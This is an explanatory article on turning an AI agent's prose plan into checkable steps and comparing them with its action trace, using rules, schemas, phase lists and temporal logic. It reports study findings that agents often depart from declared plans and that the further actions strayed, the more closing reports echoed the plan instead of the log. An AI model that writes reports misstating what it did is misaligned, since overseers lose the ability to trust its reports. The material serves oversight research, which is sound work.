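# Splitting an AI agent's written plan into steps that can be checked

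## What a written plan contains and what a checkable step is

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act through tools. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Many agents also write down what they intend to do, before the first action or between later ones. This plan is sometimes a numbered list, but often a paragraph of ordinary prose.

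The plan text is what the agent writes about what it intends to do. The trace is the record of what then happened: the tool calls, their results and the messages the agent sent along the way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents, points out that the agent writes both its plan and its closing report, while the surrounding software logs each tool call as it happens. A message that reads "row counts verified" is therefore weaker evidence than the query that counted the rows.

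In most agents, nothing forces the actions to match the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe a plan as an ordered breakdown of a goal into steps. They call it only advisory, because the model reasons from its current context at each turn, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate there. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that agents often depart from their declared plans, so anyone who allowed a run because of its plan has reason to compare the actions with the plan afterwards.

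An agent's run may contain no written plan, or more than one. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, did not score plan-following on two of their three datasets, whose traces showed no explicit planning. In 535 of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent had both filled in a task list and written plans in prose, and the two overlapped at an average F1 of only 0.275, where 1 means full agreement. The task lists typically came early and followed the wording of the user's request, while the prose plans typically came after the agent had read some code and covered the next few edits. A checker has to choose one of these texts as the plan or pool them, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did.

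### Why the check needs a list first

A plan is a paragraph, while the trace it is compared with is a long sequence of calls, averaging about 65 per session in the coding sessions just mentioned. Whether a trace matches its plan has no settled answer until someone defines what counts as a part of the plan. Oota and colleagues had two people read 100 traces from simulated household tasks and judge, yes or no, whether the actions preserved the declared plan. The two agreed on 71 traces. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35.

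The plans printed with that study are numbered lists, so numbering alone does not solve the problem. One line reads "Go to that location and take the pillow." It contains two actions, and the reader has to look at the line above to learn which location. Some of the disagreement may come from matching steps to actions rather than from the steps themselves, and the figures do not separate the two.

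Segmentation turns plan text into a list of separate steps, each of which should be checkable. A checkable step is a single commitment that makes sense on its own and that can be checked against a trace to see whether the agent kept or broke it. A commitment is a statement that binds the agent to do something, bring something about or avoid something.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used a similar definition for the files in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. They kept an instruction only if it was explicit (the file states it directly), actionable (it describes a concrete behaviour an agent can perform) and observable (somebody could check compliance from the files the agent produced). A model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and labelled 6,552 of them (44%) as meeting all three criteria. In a sample that a person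 checked by hand, 585 of 2,114 (28%) met them.

Whether a step is observable depends on what the trace records as well as on the instruction. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but Voria and colleagues had to discard it because a linter that finds nothing wrong leaves the files unchanged. A trace that logs commands would show whether the linter ran. A list of steps therefore makes sense only together with a statement of what the trace contains.

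### A plan taken apart by hand

Take an agent whose job is to repair a nightly data import. It writes:

> I'll check the import log to find out why last night's run failed. If the source schema changed, I'll update the mapping file and rerun the import; otherwise I may need to contact the vendor. Then make sure the row counts match, and leave the production table alone until the tests pass.

These three sentences contain six stated steps and at least one that the agent left out.

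1. Check the import log. This is a firm action. "To find out why last night's run failed" gives its purpose and adds no second action, though an agent that opened the log and closed it again would have kept the letter of the step and little else.
2. Update the mapping file, if the source schema changed. The condition is the step's trigger: until it holds, the step is not due.
3. Rerun the import, under the same trigger. The word "if" occurs once and governs both actions, so a list that splits them has to copy the condition into each.
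4. Contact the vendor, if the schema did not change. The opposite trigger sits inside the single word "otherwise", and "may need to" is a hedge, wording that weakens a commitment.
5. The row counts match. This is a result step: it names a state to reach and leaves the action open. It also leaves open which counts the agent has in mind.
6. The production table stays as it is until the tests pass. This is a limit, a step about what the agent will not do or what must stay true.
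7. Somebody runs the tests. This is an unsaid step, something the plan needs but does not state. If no one runs them, the limit never lifts. The text does not settle whether the agent, a colleague or a scheduled job is supposed to.

Even a short plan can be unclear about how its steps depend on each other. An example is "If the schema has changed, rerun the import; otherwise, write to the vendor. Then compare the counts." "Then" might mean after the rerun, or after whichever branch the agent took. If the agent wrote to the vendor, there would be no new import and perhaps no counts worth comparing.

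### The record for each step

A list of phrases loses too much of this information, so each step needs a small record. Most of the record's parts come from research on software agents that make promises to one another. Following that research, *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as a tuple ⟨*x*, *y*, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which a debtor *x* owes a creditor *y* the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless something (ρ) releases the debtor. The paper's program for finding such promises in chatbot replies stores, among other things, the exact words, the action, who is to perform it, the kind of trigger and any time expression.

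Tang and colleagues also give a useful list of what doesn't count as a promise. They exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions to the user and polite closings, because these don't commit the agent to anything. They also exclude narration of what the agent is about to do within the same turn, such as "let me check that" followed by a tool call, because they study promises that extend beyond the conversation. Plan checking can use the same form of record, but it has to include this narration, which is most of its material.

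For plan text the record needs eight fields. Here they are for the third step and the sixth.

| Field | Rerun the import | Leave the production table alone |
|---|---|---|
| Source words | "If the source schema changed, I'll … rerun the import" | "leave the production table alone until the tests pass" |
| Actor | The agent ("I'll") | The agent, by carry-over from "I'll" |
| Action or state | Run again | No change |
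| Object | The import that failed last night | The production table |
| Trigger | The source schema changed | None; applies from the start |
| Order | After the mapping file update | Ends when the tests pass |
| Strength of commitment | Firm, once the trigger holds | Firm |
| What would settle it | Kept: a call that starts the import after the edit to the mapping file. Broken: the trace shows a changed schema and no such call by the end. Not due: the schema had not changed. | Broken: any write to the table before a passing test result. Kept: no such write, in a trace that logs every write. |

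The third field reads "action or state" because some steps, like the matching row counts, describe a state. Read strictly, the actionability test that Voria and colleagues used would exclude such a step because it describes no behaviour, but the agent clearly took on an obligation by writing it.

The last field is the most important, and it is best to fill it in before anyone opens the trace, because a reader who already knows what the agent did can usually find some sense in which it did what it wrote. Two studies take this approach. Voria and colleagues had their model write down, for every instruction, the behaviour in the files that would show compliance, and 97.5% of these descriptions passed a human check. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark built on interactive stories, gives each commitment in the story its own satisfaction condition. The judging model may mark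 a commitment as satisfied only if a recorded fact meets that condition, and the commitment stays pending if the evidence is ambiguous.

The entry "not due" keeps a checker from counting a step as followed when its condition never arose. If a plan says to rerun the import when the schema changes, and the schema never changes, the agent has neither followed nor broken that step. The checking scripts that Voria and colleagues generated tended to look for a violation and report compliance when they found none, even if the instruction didn't apply to the change. Without a separate filter for whether an instruction applied, those empty passes would have inflated every figure in the study.

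### Losing a commitment and inventing one

Splitting a plan into steps can drop a commitment the agent made or add one it did not. Either error carries over into the verdict on whether the agent followed its plan.

Suppose the schema did change. Five of the six stated steps then apply, all but the one about the vendor. The agent reads the log, edits the mapping file, reruns the import and gets the row counts to match, but it writes to the production table before any test has passed. Scored against a correct list, it kept four steps out of five. If the segmentation omitted the limit on writing to production, the agent scores four out of four, and the score misses its one serious breach. If the list includes the limit but also adds "the agent runs the tests", when a scheduled job was going to run them, the agent scores four out of six and is marked down for a step it never promised.

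Dropping the condition "if the source schema changed" from a list of steps also adds two unconditional promises that weren't in the plan. An agent that finds a full disk, and so rightly leaves the mapping file alone, then fails two checks even though it did what its plan allowed.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand for invented and missed steps. They drew 50 passages of plan text at random and compared each with the steps a language model had extracted from it. Of the 171 extracted steps, 33 (19%) were not in the text. If none of those 33 occurred in the traces, an agent that did everything it wrote would still score only 81%. The model missed no clearly stated intention in 41 of the 50 passages. Because this figure counts passages rather than intentions, the share of intentions missed is unknown.

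Invented steps might well occur, and they would raise the score. Some were intentions that the model inferred from the description of a fix. In the import example, the model would turn the remark "the mapping file lacks the new column" into the step "add the new column". An agent would probably do that anyway, and would then get credit for following a plan it had not stated. The other invented steps came from plans that the agent was describing, not proposing.

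Missed items can also be the more common of the two errors. Tang and colleagues built a program that flags replies containing promises to chatbot users. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its flags, but it caught only 69% of the replies in which they had found a promise. These figures are for promises, so they do not transfer to plans.

Lost commitments are also harder to notice than invented steps. A reader can catch an invented step by looking for its source words and finding none, but a lost commitment leaves nothing in the list to check, so the reader has to go back to the full plan to find it. Voria and colleagues had their annotator review whole files because a sample of single extracted instructions could never reveal an omission.

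### Four ways to get from the paragraph to a verdict

Rules can split the text at sentence ends, list numbers and words such as "then", and discard anything that doesn't name an action. Oota and colleagues clean declared plans this way before matching them to a trace. The plan can instead have a fixed form, with set fields or phases, like the four that Liu and colleagues use for software repair: navigate, reproduce the bug, patch and validate. A model can also rewrite the prose as single commitments, a technique that comes from fact-checking. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) contains a prompt of this kind that extracts "atomic actions" from research plans. Or a model can read the plan and the trace together and grade how well they match, without a list of steps fixed beforehand. This is whole-plan judging, which Jia and colleagues use for their plan-adherence score.

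Judging a plan as a whole can still involve splitting it into steps. Oota and colleagues also use a judge model that grades adherence from 0 to 3, and they prompt it to break the plan into executable units before scoring. The model makes a new list of units for each grading, so the list may differ from one grading to the next.

Approaches differ on several questions that the import plan raises, including how small a step should be. An atomic step is one that can't be divided further without losing meaning, but people disagree about where that point lies, and "update the mapping file and rerun the import" could reasonably be one step or two. Approaches also differ on whether "I may need to contact the vendor" commits the agent to anything, how to treat a conditional step whose condition is never met, and what evidence to look for when a step names a result but no action. They must also decide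 whether to include steps the plan leaves unstated. The prompt in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* forbids the model to infer any step that isn't in the text. This rule prevents invented steps, but the resulting list will omit the test run needed to protect the production table.

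## Splitting the text by rules

A program that splits plan text by fixed rules always produces the same steps from the same text, and anyone who doubts a step can find the rule that produced it. It costs almost nothing to run, which matters when there are thousands of sessions to check. Every step is a piece of the agent's own text, so none can be made up. By contrast, 19% of the language model's steps that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand were made up.

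That last advantage covers the words but not always the commitment, because a step can lose its condition in the cut.

### Finding the plan

The program first has to find the plan in the agent's output. Oota and colleagues instructed their judge model to take the first section labelled PLAN, fall back on the opening reasoning if there is no label, and report that there is no plan if there is neither. A program can search for a label, but the fallback takes judgement. The import plan has no label and no numbered lines, so it would need the fallback.

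List markers are a weak sign that a passage is a plan. Evidence comes from earlier work on extracting procedures from manuals and support pages. *Extracting Procedural Knowledge from Technical Documents* (Agarwal, Atreja and Agarwal, 2020) found in a small manual count that only 30–40% of the enumerated lists were procedures. *Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents* (2018) reports a similar figure of 43%, or 405 of about 949 annotated lists. Agents also number their findings and options, so a program that treats every numbered list as a plan would mistake these for steps.

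Agarwal and colleagues first deployed a version that needed no training, found its weaknesses in use, and replaced it with a classifier trained on layout and wording. They tested the classifier on 434 blocks of text, of which 120 were procedures. It classified 88.9% of the blocks correctly, compared with the 72% that would be correct if every block were labelled "not a procedure". Its precision (the share of flagged blocks that were procedures) was 0.776, and its recall (the share of procedures it flagged) was 0.841. Removing the layout cues, such as heading depth and list length, lowered precision to 0.644 and raised recall slightly, so layout mainly helped to rule out lists that weren't procedures. Removing the cues about action sentences lowered recall to 0.613, so wording helped more than layout in finding procedures.

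### Cutting the text and filtering the pieces

The program cuts the plan at list items, sentence ends and semicolons, and at "and" or "then" between two verbs. Each of these rules needs exceptions. Cutting at every full stop would break the file name "mapping.csv" in two. The "and" in "compare the source and target counts" joins two nouns, so the program shouldn't cut there. It needs a grammatical parser to tell verbs from nouns, and the parser is usually a trained model itself. The parser's output is repeatable but sometimes wrong. Feng, Zhuo and Kambhampati (2018) point out in *Extracting Action Sequences from Texts Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these errors carry over into the extracted actions.

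The filter then drops pieces that name no action. Agarwal and colleagues treated imperatives ("click Start") as actions by default. For other sentences they trained a second classifier on the vocabulary and on three properties of the main verb:

- Tense: instructions are mostly in the present, while the past tense usually reports something that has already happened.
- Voice: instructions are mostly active.
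- Polarity: instructions are mostly positive, while a negative sentence tends to name something the reader should not do, or something beside the point.

This classifier was right on 80% of 86 held-out sentences. With a test that small, its true accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower.

The tense cue should transfer well to agents, whose messages mix plans with reports such as "I updated the mapping file". The polarity cue is risky because a sentence like "don't write to the production table" adds little to a manual's list of actions but may be the most important commitment in a plan. The import plan's phrase "leave the production table alone" would pass the filter because it is grammatically positive, but the filter could remove the same limit if an agent phrased it with "don't".

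### Reducing each piece to a verb and an object

The simplest extraction rule takes the main verb of each sentence as the action and the verb's object as the thing acted on. Feng and colleagues tested this rule with an off-the-shelf parser on Windows help pages, cooking tutorials and WikiHow articles about home and garden. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100) was 63 to 67 on action names and only 39 to 43 on objects. Their trained extractor scored 75 to 93 on names and 75 to 95 on objects.

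They also give an example in which plain extraction reverses an instruction. A recipe for fried rice tells the cook to make the rice the day before or use leftovers, and to keep the rice cold and not heat it. Plain extraction returns cook(rice), use(leftover rice), remember(thing), heat(rice) and keep(rice, cold). This list includes both alternatives as if the cook had to do both, and it tells the cook to heat the rice, which the recipe forbids.

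Extraction rules also tend to get the order wrong. *GPT3-to-plan* (Olmo, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) notes that most extractors assume actions happen in the order of the sentences. One of its test texts mentions eventually clicking the "advanced" tab before it mentions another click that has to come first. GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, put the clicks in the right order, but the paper had only three such examples and called the evidence anecdotal. In extraction, GPT-3 scored higher than the parser rule on action names in the Windows pages (86 against 63) and lower in the other five comparisons. That result is too old to be much evidence about current models.

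Manuals are probably the easy case. *Automated Action Model Acquisition from Narrative Texts* (2023) notes that most earlier extraction work used recipes, game instructions and user guides, and so avoided much of the difficulty of narrative prose. An agent's plan falls between a manual and a narrative, since it lists actions but also gives reasons, doubts and alternatives. The scores above would therefore probably be lower on plan text.

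### The rules applied to the import plan

Here is the import plan after cutting at sentences, semicolons and verbs joined by "and", with the main-verb rule applied by hand.

| Piece | Verb and object | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I'll check the import log to find out why last night's run failed | check(import log) | The purpose is gone |
| If the source schema changed, I'll update the mapping file | update(mapping file) | The trigger is gone |
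| rerun the import | rerun(import) | The trigger stayed behind in the piece above |
| otherwise I may need to contact the vendor | need() | The action is gone, and "otherwise" has nothing to refer to |
| Then make sure the row counts match | make() | The state to reach is gone |
| leave the production table alone until the tests pass | leave(production table) | A limit now looks like an action, placed last although it applies from the start |

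The program produced six pieces, the same number as the stated steps in the hand-made list, so comparing the counts would not reveal its errors. The first piece is usable, but the next two have lost their conditions, and the last three no longer describe anything that could be confirmed from a trace.

Better rules can fix some of these errors. One rule can skip "need to" and return contact(vendor), and another can copy an "if" clause onto every verb it governs, although decision points usually need their own set of rules. People can inspect each fix, which is an advantage over retraining a model. But the fixes depend on phrasing. A rule written for "may need to" doesn't handle "it might be worth contacting the vendor", and the program's maintainers only discover the gap by reading plans it has already split.

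### A verifier for declared plans

The most developed use of rules on agents' plans is the verifier that Oota and colleagues built. They tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software). In their Plan+ReAct condition, the model chooses a style of planning and writes a plan. The plan then goes as context to ReAct, a general-purpose agent loop that doesn't enforce it.

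The verifier works as follows:

1. It removes text that names no action from the declared steps.
2. It compares each remaining step with the executed actions by intent (the kind of action) and target (the thing acted on), using rules written separately for each benchmark.
3. It sets aside steps that correspond to no executable action as unscorable. The study excludes runs with no scorable or matchable steps and reports them separately.
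4. It assigns steps to actions in order, and allows any number of extra actions in between.
5. It passes the run only if every scorable step has a match in the declared order.

The fourth stage uses dynamic programming to find the best assignment of steps to actions that preserves their order. A greedy matcher would take the first action that fits each step and move on, which can miss matches. Suppose the plan is A, B, C and the agent did B, C, A. The greedy matcher pairs A with the last action and has nothing left for B and C, so it finds one match. The best ordered assignment has two. If each step either fits an action or doesn't, both methods give the same pass-or-fail result, because a greedy matcher finds a complete ordered match whenever one exists. Their results can differ when only some steps match or when some fits count as better than others.

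The rules work well on a plan like this one from the study: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in it. Each line is one command with a named object. The matcher only has to map "sink" to "sinkbasin 1" and "put" to the action "move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1". Such mappings are easy to write for a household with a short list of permitted commands. They are harder for software repair, where the planner's instructions suggest steps such as "check for other call sites". An agent could do that with any of several search commands, and the step doesn't specify what to search for.

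The pillow plan is harder. It has six steps for putting two pillows on a sofa. The first step, "Look around and identify the location of a pillow," matches no line in the printed list of executed actions, because looking around is a separate tool in this setup and the model identifies a location without producing an action. The fourth step repeats the first for the second pillow. The natural treatment is to call both steps unscorable, but that leaves a third of the plan unchecked.

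The second step is the two-action line quoted earlier, "Go to that location and take the pillow". If the program leaves it whole and matches it on "take" and "pillow", nothing checks the "go to". Oota and colleagues don't say how the verifier handles such items. Elsewhere, in their instructions to a planner, they count "take the mug and heat it" as two actions, so by that standard this item should be two steps.

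A program that reads only the plan can't fully resolve "that location". A rule can copy "the location of a pillow" from the text into the second step, but only the trace shows that the location is an armchair. Here, filling in the missing reference and matching the step to the run are the same task, so the list of steps can't be completed until someone opens the trace.

The four steps that don't involve looking match the trace in order. The agent takes the first pillow from the armchair, places it on the sofa, then does the same with the second. But right after its first "take", it also issues a "take" for the second pillow, well before the plan calls for it. The verifier allows extra actions, so it ignores this one. It also doesn't check whether an action succeeded, which the study evaluates separately. A strict human reader might count the early attempt as a departure from the plan.

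On the import plan, the pass rule gives wrong results. If the extraction recovers contact(vendor), every agent that follows the plan will fail, because the plan calls for either rerunning the import or contacting the vendor, and the verifier requires both. If the extraction misses the vendor, the only scorable steps are checking the log, updating the mapping file and rerunning the import. An agent that does those three in order passes, even if it writes to the production table before any test has run.

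### How often agents kept their plans

The table below gives the percentage of Plan+ReAct runs that passed the verifier. Each cell shows the lowest and highest of the three models' averages over three repeated runs.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0.0–1.2 | 0.0 |
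| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0.0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

These figures come from the results table, which differs from the study's text in two places. The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but the table lists Gemma-4-26B at 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the text gives 65.6–69.1% and plans averaging under four steps, while the table gives 42.2–67.9% and averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps. Some cells for very short and very long plans are based on few runs. For example, DeepSeek-V4's 53.3% on the shortest ALFWorld plans has a standard deviation of 37.7 points.

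The share of runs that pass falls steeply as plans get longer, though a rule that fails the whole run for one missed step would cause some of that fall by itself. On ALFWorld, 30.5–49.4% of runs with step-by-step plans passed, compared with 0.8–11.4% of runs with hierarchical plans, which break goals into subgoals. The hierarchical plans had about twice as many steps, so the effects of planning style and plan length are hard to separate.

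Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable because each benchmark has its own matching rules. A low score on SWE-bench could mean that agents abandon their plans more often there, or that the rules for code miss more of what agents do.

### The check against human readers

Oota and colleagues also compared the verifier with the two people who had judged 100 ALFWorld runs. Its agreement with them was κ = 0.31 and 0.34, close to the 0.35 between the two people. They take this as a sign that the verifier is about as consistent with people as people are with each other, and that its disagreement with them doesn't come mainly from a systematic bias in the verifier.

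κ makes its correction for chance as follows:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each judge kept the same totals of yes and no answers but assigned them to runs at random. With *p*ₒ at 0.71 and κ at 0.35, *p*ₑ is about 0.55. Judges answering at random would have agreed on about 55 of the 100 runs. By reading the traces, they agreed on 16 more, out of a possible 45.

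Matching that level is only weak support for the rules. If every run has a correct answer, about half of the sampled runs kept the plan, and all judges make independent errors at the same rate in both directions, a κ of 0.35 between the two people means that each was right about 80% of the time. The verifier would have been right roughly 76% to 79% of the time. A perfect verifier would have scored about 0.59 against each person, so the low human agreement doesn't explain why the verifier stayed near 0.3. These assumptions are crude, but they imply that the verifier misjudges more than a fifth of the sampled runs, which is about as large as the share of ALFWorld runs it passes.

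The independence assumption may also make the verifier look more accurate than it is. If the rules and the people make the same mistakes, such as missing the early grab for the second pillow, their agreement rises even though neither is more accurate. κ also doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a verifier that fails too many runs can get the same score as one that passes too many.

The agreement between the two people also varied by model, from 0.42 on Gemma-4-26B's runs to 0.19 on Qwen3.6-35B's, though the second figure comes from only 18 runs. The check covered only ALFWorld, where the list of permitted commands makes rules easiest to write, so it did not test the rules for websites or code. It also tested only the final verdict, not the list of steps. A verifier that drops one step and wrongly matches another can still reach the same verdict as a careful reader, and those errors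 would not show up in these figures.

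## Putting the plan into a fixed form: schemas, phase lists and formal languages

Splitting prose plans with rules produces errors because the writer doesn't have to specify where each step ends, which actions an "if" covers or what counts as success. An agent could specify these details by writing its plan in a format with a fixed place for each. Alternatively, a program could translate the finished prose into a language in which every expression has exactly one meaning.

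Fixed forms differ in how much of a plan they specify. A list of strings specifies only where each item starts and stops. Typed fields also specify what each part of an item is for. A predefined list of phases limits which steps can exist, and a formal model defines what counts as following or violating a step. Stricter forms drop some of what the agent wrote or require it to decide things it had left open.

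### A list of strings

Here is the import plan as an agent might enter it in a to-do list:

1. Check the import log
2. If the schema changed, update the mapping file and rerun the import
3. Contact the vendor if needed
4. Make sure the row counts match
5. Leave the production table alone until the tests pass

A program can extract five items without a parser, but the items are no easier to check. "Update the mapping file and rerun the import" is still two actions under one condition. "Contact the vendor if needed" is still hedged, and now depends on the agent's judgement rather than the state of the schema. The row counts are still a result with no action, and the agent can't mark the limit on the production table as done, as it could a task.

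Coding agents already keep lists of this kind. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found calls to two task-list tools, TaskCreate and TaskUpdate, in 1,211 of their 5,851 sessions, most of which came from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They copied the planned items directly from these calls without using a model, so this method could not introduce invented steps, as their extraction from prose had.

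But the task lists covered only part of what the agents planned. About four sessions in five had no task list. Of the 45,206 planned items in the collection, 28,260 (63%) came from prose. A checker that read only the task lists would have missed most of the plan text, including some in sessions where the agent kept a list.

A stored list can also change during the run. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness (the software around the model) with a planning tool called `update_plan`. Each call to it replaces the whole stored plan. If the agent drops "make sure the row counts match" from its second version, a checker that looks only at the final list finds every item done. To detect the dropped step, the checker has to collect each version of the plan from the tool calls in the trace. It also needs a rule for whether, and until when, an agent may withdraw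 a step.

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source repositories. In 54 of them, headings marked implementation steps, such as updating files or removing obsolete code. Sections on testing and validation contained the checks, success criteria and expected behaviour. This division is useful to a checker because the headings alone separate actions from results. But 66 of the 85 files came from a single repository, so the pattern may largely reflect one project's habits.

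OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives developers a template for such a file, called an ExecPlan. Developers tell Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to use the template for complex features and large rewrites. They can add or remove required sections, so ExecPlans may differ between projects. The name is arbitrary and OpenAI did not train Codex on it, so the form depends on the model following written instructions.

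### What the coding sessions showed

With planned items from both sources in hand, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich still had to compare them with the log. They reduced every planned item and every tool call to one of six types: reading, writing, executing, fetching from the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and other. Cue words in the text decided the type of a planned item. The tool's name and command decided the type of a call. They then measured how far the run departed from the plan:

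Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*P* is the sequence of planned types and *L* is the sequence of types in the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. The measure is 0 if every planned type occurs in the planned order and 1 if none occurs. Over the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the measure averaged 0.357. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

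This comparison loses much of the detail in the original items. "Rerun the import" becomes "execute", and any shell command at the right point in the log will match it. The abandonment rate uses an even looser test, counting a planned type as abandoned only if it never occurs, and the median session had 59 actions. But invented steps and conditional steps whose conditions were never met can also count as abandoned, which pushes the rate up. The true share of abandoned commitments could therefore be higher or lower than 27.7%.

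The study also gives a reason not to use the agent's closing report to confirm steps. The further the agent's actions departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the log (Spearman correlation 0.55). An agent that skipped a step is therefore more likely to write a report that reads as though it followed the plan. The departures had no measurable relation to whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so they were not obviously harmful.

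### Fields with a type

A schema divides each item into named fields and restricts what each field may contain. This table shows the import plan in a schema with four fields.

| Tool | Object | Waits for | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | Import log | Nothing | Cause of the failure found |
| Edit file | Mapping file | Log read; schema changed | Mapping covers the new schema |
| Run job | Import | Mapping file edited | Job ends without an error |
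| Send message | Vendor | Log read; schema did not change | Message sent |
| Database query | Row counts, source and target | Import rerun | Counts are equal |
| (none) | Production table | Nothing | No write before a passing test |

The two actions that shared an "if" now have separate rows, and the dependency column records the condition for each. A program can sort the rows, look for circular dependencies, and match tool names directly against the trace.

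Several cells hold details that the agent's prose never mentioned, namely a database query, an import that ends without an error, and which counts to compare. An empty cell would have exposed each gap, which is an advantage of the form. But an agent that has to fill every cell will make some commitments it would not otherwise have made. If it later compares the counts with a script, it violates its own "tool" entry even though it is doing the check it had planned. A schema can avoid this by accepting "undecided" as a value.

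The schema also cannot record "may need to", so the vendor step looks as firm as the others. The limit on production has no tool, so a schema that requires one would either exclude the limit or misrepresent it as an action. A usable schema for plans therefore needs at least a field for how firm each step is and a separate type of entry for limits.

Success conditions are hard to write before the run because the agent hasn't yet seen what it will work on. Oota and colleagues had a model write yes-or-no criteria for household tasks before any run existed. They told the model not to name a specific room or object, since it had not observed one, and to make every criterion checkable from a plain description of what the agent did. Because the criteria came from the task, they measure whether an agent did the job, not whether it followed its plan. The same restriction would suit plans, since a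 condition like "the counts are equal" is safer at the start than one that names a table the agent has yet to find.

### A fixed list of phases

A designer can go further and fix the steps themselves. Liu and colleagues did this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair bugs in real software. They used four models, two benchmarks and eight versions of the plan. The agents didn't write these plans. The standard version, with its four phases, was part of the instructions they received, so there was no plan text to segment. Only the actions needed labels, which a program assigned by these rules:

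- Navigate: looking at files and directories.
- Reproduce: writing or running a new test before any edit to the application's code.
- Patch: editing the application's code.
- Validate: writing or running a new test after such an edit.

Running tests that already existed falls outside the four phases, unless the version of the plan includes it. Actions such as checking which packages are present also fall outside them.

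The compliance score combines three fractions:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of the planned phases that occur at all. POC is the share that occur in the right relative order, going by the first time each phase appears. PPF falls when the agent takes kinds of action outside the plan. For example, an agent that navigates, patches and submits covers two of four planned phases, so its PPC is 0.5. Those two phases are in order, but POC also divides by four, so it is 0.5 as well. Skipped phases therefore lower the score through both PPC and POC. If the agent takes no actions outside the plan, PPF is 1 and the score is about 0.63.

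To test the labels, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's answers. Fleiss' κ, which extends the chance correction to more than two judges, was 0.99 across the two people and the program, which is close to perfect agreement. The two people who judged whole household plans reached only 0.35, but their task was very different. The sample was the first occurrence of each phase in 80 runs, so it left out later occurrences and actions from outside the plan, where borderline cases are more likely. The test also did not measure how well a plan can be split, since the four phases were given.

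The labels depend on a step's position, which causes a problem in one of the eight versions, where agents were told to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Under the rules above, a new test after a patch counts as validation. If the same rules applied to this version, an agent that followed it exactly would appear to have skipped reproduction, and its order score could not exceed 0.75. No model averaged above 0.75 in that version. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better for them. Some may well have done so, but low order scores are weak evidence of it if an agent that followed the instructions exactly could not have scored above 0.75 either.

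Four phases also leave out most of what an agent can promise. The import plan would reduce to something like "investigate, fix, verify", with no mention of the vendor or the limit on the production table. An agent that read the log, edited the wrong file and ran any check would comply fully. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that phases can omit fine-grained or project-specific actions, but argue that the phases still capture the core stages of a repair.

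Matching a general phase is also weak evidence of following a plan because the agent might have done the same thing without one. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the model Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in most runs. GPT-5 mini kept to a subset of those phases. An agent is much less likely to update one particular mapping file without a plan that says to, so matching a specific step is stronger evidence.

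### Translating the plan into logic

A formal language has a fixed grammar and fixed rules of meaning, so a program can work out whether a given run satisfies an expression. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In it, F *p* means that *p* is true at some point, G *p* that *p* is true at every point, and *p* U *q* that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, which must eventually happen. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Three parts of the import plan could look like this:

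| Plan text | Formula |
|---|---|
| If the schema changed, update the mapping file and rerun the import | changed → F(update ∧ F rerun) |
| Make sure the row counts match | F counts_match |
| Leave the production table alone until the tests pass | (¬write) U tests_pass |

Each formula is exact, but it may not be what the agent meant. F counts_match is true if the counts agreed for a moment before the import ran. The formula for the production table is false if the tests never pass, even if the agent never touches the table. A translator who thinks the agent promised only not to write to the table before the tests pass would write ((¬write) U tests_pass) ∨ G ¬write instead. The English fits both readings, so someone has to choose between them. LTL also has no operator for "may". A formula that allows the agent either to contact the vendor or not to is true of every run, so it can't be used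 to check anything.

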